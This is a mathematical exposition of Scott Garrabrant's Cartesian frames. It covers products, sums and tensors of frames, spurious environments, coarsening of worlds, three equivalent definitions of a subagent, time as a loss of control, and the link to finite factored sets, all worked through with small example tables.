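The product has two columns, rain and sun, and its rows are the four pairs of choices. For example, the pair (umbrella, no umbrella) gives the row ur, ns, which is the policy "carry only in rain". Garrabrant points out that the product is the 4×2 frame of the agent that knows the weather. The sum of the same two frames is the frame of the agent that chooses both the umbrella and the weather.

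A set S is observable in C exactly when C is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁ in which every world of C₀ is in S and no world of C₁ is.

Such a product makes S observable because, for any two of its options (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), the option (a₀, b₁) copies the first when the world is in S and the second when it is not. The converse uses the earlier fact that if S is observable, every column of C lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Let C₀ consist of the columns inside S and C₁ of those outside, with all of C's rows in both. A row of C₀ & C₁ joins the inside part of one row of C to the outside part of another. Because S is observable, C already contains every such row, so the product adds only duplicates.

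Control has a matching description in terms of sums. Let 1_S be the frame with a single row that lists the worlds in S, and let W∖S be the set of worlds outside S. A morphism from 1_S to C picks out a row of C that lies entirely in S, so one exists exactly when S is ensurable. A morphism from 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S} to C amounts to a morphism from each part to C, so one exists exactly when S is controllable.

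### Choice and uncertainty

The sum and the product are related by transposition: C & D = (C* ⊕ D*)*. To form a product, one can exchange agent and environment in both frames, take the sum, and exchange them back. This is convenient, but it may seem suspicious because transposition treats rows and columns as the same kind of possibility, even though the rows are things an agent can choose and the columns may be only things it doesn't know.

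Garrabrant admits that swapping agent and environment "may be doing something weird", since "possible" can mean different things for each. The environment's columns can also be read as choices. If they represent uncertainty instead, he accepts the swap as an interesting duality in which "I could do X" changes places with "the world could have property Y", and "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" With probabilities added, mixed strategies (in which an agent randomises) would change places with probabilistic uncertainty.

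This makes sense of the symmetry, but choice and uncertainty are still different. When the environment is another player, transposing the frame gives that player's view of the game. When the environment is the weather, the transposed umbrella frame has an "agent" that controls whether it rains. If the original agent then learns that it will rain, we delete the sun column, and the weather loses an option in the transposed frame even though the weather itself hasn't changed. The theorems hold whether the environment represents choice or uncertainty, so the modeller has to keep track of which it is.

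### Teams

The tensor product describes two agents that work as a team. Suppose one player picks x and another picks y, each from {0, 1}, and the world is the pair (x, y). Their frames are:

| First player | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| x = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

| Second player | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| y = 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

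The team's options are the four pairs of choices. An environment for the team is a morphism from the first player's frame to the dual of the second's. It consists of a function g, which turns each choice x of the first player into an environment for the second, and a function h, which turns each choice y of the second player into an environment for the first. The two players must end up in the same world, which here means (x, h(y)) = (g(x), y) for every x and y. There are four candidates for each function, but only one of the sixteen pairs works, the one with g(x) = x and h(y) = y. The team frame therefore has four rows and one column, so the team determines the world completely.

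When a third person is involved, more environments remain. In Garrabrant's example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and each world records who voted in favour. Two of the 256 pairs of functions from Jack's frame to the dual of Kate's are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. The frame for Jack and Kate as a team is the transpose of Luke's frame.

The tensor makes sense only for agents that do not overlap. If one agent can ensure S and the other can prevent it, any environment for the team would have to produce a world both inside and outside S, so the team has no environments. The tensor of an agent with itself also has no environments if the agent controls anything.

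Two other operations are related to the tensor. *Par*, written C ⅋ D, is (C* ⊗ D*)*, the tensor with the roles of agent and environment exchanged. Garrabrant expects to use it rarely, because it has no options if anything outside both agents settles a fact about the world. The *internal hom*, written C ⊸ D, has the morphisms from C to D as its options and the pairs (a, f) as its environments, where a is an option of C and f is an environment of D. Garrabrant compares it to a football team D with a gap where the player C should be.

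### Spurious environments

Sums and tensors sometimes contain environments that the modeller did not intend. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, gives an example of each. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. Alice's utility is 2 if both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does and 1 if neither does. Her frame should be the sum of a frame in which she is committed to cooperating and one in which she is committed to defecting. But the sum has four columns:

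| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns would be right if Bob could see Alice's move.

In the example for the tensor, two players each have a button that destroys the Earth, and the possible worlds differ only in whether the Earth survives. As a team, the players should have a single environment, in which the Earth survives if neither presses their button. The tensor adds a second environment, in which the Earth is destroyed whatever they do. Including it would be right if a third person had a button.

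A more detailed set of worlds solves the problem with the buttons. If each world records who pressed, the game becomes the (x, y) game above, and only one morphism remains. This does not work for Alice, because a sum pairs every environment of one frame with every environment of the other, however detailed the worlds are.

Garrabrant lets the modeller delete columns, within limits. A *sub-sum* of C and D keeps a set X of the sum's columns such that the rows from A still form a frame equivalent to C, and the rows from B a frame equivalent to D. Of the sixteen ways to choose columns from Alice's table, the seven that keep all four utilities give sub-sums. One of these is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and another keeps only the columns in which Bob copies Alice or does the opposite. The definition therefore excludes bad deletions but does not identify the right frame.

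A *sub-tensor* keeps a set X of the tensor's columns such that we can still recover each agent's original frame, up to equivalence, by moving the other agent's options into the environment. For C, this means the frame with options A and environments B × X must be equivalent to C. The button game has two sub-tensors, one with the spurious column and one without it. If C and D each contain at least one world but there is no morphism from C to D*, no sub-tensor exists, because the tensor has no columns and we can recover neither original frame.

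## How to find subagents and change the level of detail

The button game had a spurious environment only when its worlds left out who pressed the button. Since the choice of the set of worlds W affects the results, a modeller needs a way to move a frame from one set to another. Garrabrant's method for this also leads to a definition of a subagent that covers both a member of a team and an agent that has ruled out some of its own options.

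### Making the worlds coarser

Let p be a function from W to another set V. We turn a frame C over W into a frame over V by applying p to every entry and keeping the same rows and columns. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), the fifth post in Garrabrant's series on frames, writes the result p°(C).

Every morphism (g, h) between frames over W is also a morphism between the new frames over V, because a · h(f) and g(a) ⋆ f are the same world and p therefore sends them to the same element of V. p° also preserves composites and identities, so it is a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V). If every element of V is p(w) for some world w, then V is a *coarse* version of W.

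Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that can ask for chocolate but doesn't know which snacks are available:

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

This matrix has no duplicates. Now let p record only how much the agent enjoys its snack, with p(apple) = p(orange) = 2 and p(chocolate) = 3. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now the same, and so are the last two, so merging leaves a 2×2 matrix:

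| | only fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 3 |
| do not ask | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has disappeared, and so have the environments that differed only in the fruit. The remaining detail is enough to make the decision, because asking is never worse and sometimes better.

Coarsening preserves every morphism and can create new ones. For example, the umbrella frame without a forecast has no morphism to the frame in which the weather depends on the umbrella. If we record only the weather, both rows of the first frame become "rain, sun", which is also a row of the second frame. Sending both options to that row gives a morphism. Whether one agent counts as at least as strong as another therefore depends on the level of detail.

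Coarsening two frames before taking their sum or product gives the same result as coarsening afterward. The order does matter for the tensor, as the button game shows. The tensor of the players' detailed frames has one environment, and still has one if we then forget who pressed. If we forget who pressed in each player's frame first, the tensor has two environments.

### Observation depends on the description

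Let T be a subset of V, and let S be the set of worlds that p maps into T. A row of C lies inside S exactly when the same row of p°(C) lies inside T, so S is ensurable in C exactly when T is ensurable in p°(C), and the same is true of control.

Observability carries over in one direction only. If S is observable in C, then T is observable in p°(C), because an option that copies two others in the required way still copies them after we apply p. The converse fails. In the counterexample in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and says whether it is prime. Each world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the AI has become hot from using energy:

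| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| say "prime" without computing | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| say "not prime" without computing | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If we ignore the heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows have the same pattern as the frame in which the agent knows the weather, so the AI observes whether the number is prime. If we include the heat, the AI does not observe this. Let a₀ be "say 'prime' without computing" and a₁ be "say 'not prime' without computing". To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option that matches a₀ on primes and a₁ on other numbers. This option would have to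 be right and cool in both columns, and the frame has no such row.

The definition requires a conditional policy to be indistinguishable, in each world, from the policy it copies. A physical agent that looks before it acts usually differs from one that doesn't, if only in heat or timing. If W is detailed enough, an agent that can act without looking may therefore observe almost nothing. This is awkward for a theory meant to treat agents as physical parts of the world, although we can usually avoid it by choosing a coarser V.

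### From coarse worlds back to detailed ones

To go from V back to W we need to restore what p forgot. Garrabrant leaves this to the environment. For the snacks, let R be the frame over W whose options are the levels of enjoyment:

| | orange | apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | orange | apple |
| 3 | chocolate | chocolate |

Given a frame Z over V, we look up the entry for an option b and an environment f. This entry is a level of enjoyment, which is a row of R, so we can then look up that row in a column e of R. The resulting frame, R°(Z), has the same options as Z, and its environments are the pairs (f, e). If Z is the 2×2 snack frame, R°(Z) is the original 2×4 matrix because the agent never chooses the fruit. Refining a coarsened frame does not always restore the original.

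### Three definitions of a subagent

The same construction works when V is the set of options of another agent instead of a coarser set of worlds. Let D be a frame over W with options B, and let M be a frame over B, so that each entry of M is an option of D. Then D°(M) describes M's agent in the wider world, where the agent's environment includes the columns of both M and D.

C is a *subagent* of D, written C ◁ D, if C is equivalent to D°(M) for some frame M over D's options. In other words, C's agent plays a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent. For example, if D's agent is a football team and C's agent is one of the players, M describes the player's interaction with the rest of the team, and the player's environment in C consists of teammates and opponents. Garrabrant calls this the *currying* definition, after the technique of turning a function of several arguments into a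 chain of functions of fewer arguments.

The *categorical* definition uses only morphisms. The dualizing object ⊥ of Chu(W) is the single-column frame whose agent picks the world. The morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one with C's columns, which are its environments. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a composite of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥.

The *covering* definition is the easiest to check. It requires that for every environment e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D with h(f) = e. This restates the categorical definition, because composing (g, h) with the morphism from D to ⊥ that picks out f gives the morphism from C to ⊥ that picks out h(f).

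To get from the covering definition to the currying one, we build a frame M whose rows are C's options and whose columns are all the morphisms (g, h) from C to D. The entry of a under (g, h) is g(a). In D°(M), the entry of a under the pair of (g, h) and f is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f). So every column of D°(M) is a column of C, and the covering condition ensures that every column of C appears. C and D°(M) are therefore the same once we merge duplicate columns.

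In the other direction, each column x of M gives a morphism from D°(M) to D that sends each option to its entry under x and each environment f of D to the pair (x, f). Together these morphisms reach every environment of D°(M). If C is only equivalent to D°(M), the same argument works with a small adjustment for duplicate columns.

### One member of a two-person team

In the game where two players choose x and y from {0, 1}, the first player's frame has two rows and two columns. The team's frame has four rows, one for each pair (x, y), and one column. The covering definition requires a morphism for each of the first player's environments:

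| Environment to cover | Forward function g | Backward function h |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | sends x to (x, 0) | sends the team's column to y = 0 |
| y = 1 | sends x to (x, 1) | sends the team's column to y = 1 |

Both satisfy the morphism equation, so the first player is a subagent of the team. Each corresponds to one choice by the teammate. A single morphism could not cover both columns of the player's frame, because it maps the team's only column to just one of them.

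Garrabrant and colleagues state the covering definition correctly, but then call it equivalent to "there is a morphism (g, h) with h surjective". That condition is too strong, because under it the player would not be a subagent of the team. Their proofs use the correct definition.

Subagency is stricter than the comparison of strength. If C ◁ D and C has at least one environment, then there is a morphism from C to D, so D's agent is at least as strong. But subagency also requires every world that occurs in C to occur in D, since every entry of C equals g(a) ⋆ f for some morphism. The handshake example had morphisms in both directions between a frame containing w₀ and w₁ and a frame containing only w₀, but only the frame containing just w₀ is a subagent of the other.

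The relation is reflexive and transitive. A personal assistant who is a subagent of the sales department is therefore also a subagent of the corporation. Yet two different frames can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

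As a team, Alice and Bob simply choose between cake and pie, and Alice is a subagent of that team. If Alice rules out letting Bob decide, the two columns of her frame become duplicates, and her frame becomes the team's frame. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. The frame ⊤, which has one option, is a subagent of every frame because it has no environments to cover, even though its agent is the strongest on the strength reading.

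### Commitments and teams

The definition combines two relationships that most people would keep apart.

An *additive* subagent is what remains of an agent after it makes a commitment. C is an additive subagent of D if, up to equivalence, C has the same columns as D and a subset of its rows. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, since she could have started with three and ruled one out.

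A *multiplicative* subagent is a member of a team. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z such that, up to equivalence, C has options X and environments Y × Z, D has options X × Y and environments Z, and each triple (x, y, z) gives the same world in both. X contains the member's choices, Y the teammates' choices and Z whatever lies outside the team.

Under the currying definition, C is an additive subagent of D if M can have a single column, and a multiplicative subagent if every option of D occurs somewhere in M. The faulty gloss on the covering definition, which uses a single morphism, in effect describes additive subagents.

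In the two-person team, the first player is a multiplicative subagent but not an additive one, because deleting rows from the team's single column cannot produce two different columns. The driver with two roads is not a multiplicative subagent, because a team member's frame contains every world in the team's frame, and hers lacks worlds 3 and 6, which are on the country road.

Some subagents are neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose the team in the (x, y) game can also decline to play, which leads to a fifth world. The first player's frame is the same as before and is still a subagent of the team's. It is not an additive subagent because it has two different columns, and it is not a multiplicative one because it lacks the fifth world. But we can obtain it from the team's frame in two steps, by having the team commit to playing and then taking one of its members.

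By the decomposition theorem, C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D. To prove the forward direction, we write C as D°(M) and define D′ as D with only those rows that occur as entries of M. D′ is an additive subagent of D because we have only deleted rows. Every option of D′ occurs in M, and D′°(M) has the same entries as D°(M), so C is a multiplicative subagent of D′. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and being a subagent is transitive.

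Garrabrant argues for treating subagency as one concept with two special cases, partly because the categorical definition is so simple. The theorem fits that view, but it equally supports treating commitment and membership as basic and "subagent" as a name for their combination.

A second decomposition theorem shows that there is a morphism from C to D exactly when, up to duplicates, we can get from C to D by deleting columns and then adding rows. The frame between these two steps is the crossword grid, which pairs C's agent with D's environment. Deleting columns means less interference, and adding rows means more options. "Stronger" mixed these two ideas because a morphism can involve either or both.

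### Time as a loss of control

So far, each option has been a single row with no internal timing, even if the option is to push a button every day for five years. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post in the series, introduces time with a game in which Yosef picks the first digit of a binary number, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third.

Yosef has eight options, since he picks the first digit and one of four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it. Zoe's four columns are her rules for the second digit: always 0, always 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef can use Zoe's digit to choose the third digit but not the first, so he does not observe the second digit in this frame. In the column where Zoe copies the first digit, her digit depends on his.

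To express this, Garrabrant *externalizes* the first digit, which means moving that choice into the environment. We sort Yosef's options into two groups by first digit. Each new option consists of one old option from each group, and the environment determines which of the two applies. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 options. After merging, the columns are the four possibilities for the first two digits, and the options are all the ways to choose the third digit based on those two. The number of options has doubled even though Yosef has lost control of a digit, because his rule for the third digit can now depend on the first.

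| Choices externalized | Options | Environments | Digits Yosef controls | Digits Yosef observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 | first, third | none |
| first digit | 16 | 4 | third | first, second |
| all three digits | 1 | 8 | none | all |

More generally, time is a sequence of partitions of W, each finer than the last. Each partition corresponds to a moment, and two histories belong to the same part if they agree up to that moment. Externalizing each partition in turn gives a sequence of agents. Each is a multiplicative subagent of the one before, with less control and more ability to observe. Garrabrant calls time "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in exchange for the ability to condition on the world.

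The loss of control follows from the definition of a team. If a member can ensure S by choosing x, then the team can ensure S by combining x with any choice by the teammates. So the earlier agent could ensure everything that the later one can.

Garrabrant set out to derive time from the matrix alone, but this does not achieve that, because the modeller supplies the partitions and the results about control and observation hold for any nested sequence, including one that starts with the third digit. Garrabrant writes that he has only begun to explore the subject. One of his suggestions for future work is to look at all pairs of partitions such that some subagent could choose the first while observing the second, and to recover time from the limits of what is possible, without choosing a sequence in advance.

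He also hoped to unify the observations an agent gains over time with those it gains from a coarser description. A reader replied under the post that the two differ, using the prime-number example. Changing every "cool" to "hot" makes primality observable, but it also removes the cool worlds from the matrix, and externalizing never removes a world. In this example, coarsening has the effect of a commitment rather than of the passage of time, since we get the same frame, up to duplicates, if the AI commits to using energy whatever it does.

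### From frames to factored sets

In 2021 Garrabrant developed another approach to time. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with several partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always determines exactly one element. The four umbrella worlds are an example with two factors, whether the agent carries an umbrella and whether it rains.

*Finite Factored Sets*, in its part on inferring time, defines a *model* of a set of outcomes as a factored set and a function from its elements to the outcomes. So every finite Cartesian frame over W with at least two rows and two columns is a model of W. The elements of the factored set are the pairs (a, e), its two factors are the option and the environment, and the function is the frame's matrix. Unlike a frame, a factored set can have more than two factors, and the definition doesn't assign any of them to an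 agent.

With the extra factors, the modeller can derive an order in time. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. With only two factors, the umbrella and the rain each come before whether they match, and there is little else to order. Yosef and Zoe's game has three natural factors: Yosef's first digit, Zoe's rule and Yosef's rule for the third digit. The first digit depends only on the first factor, the second on the first two, and the third on all three, so their histories give the right order without a sequence of partitions. The modeller still needs the factors, which Garrabrant's method of temporal inference is meant to recover from data about which variables are independent of one another.
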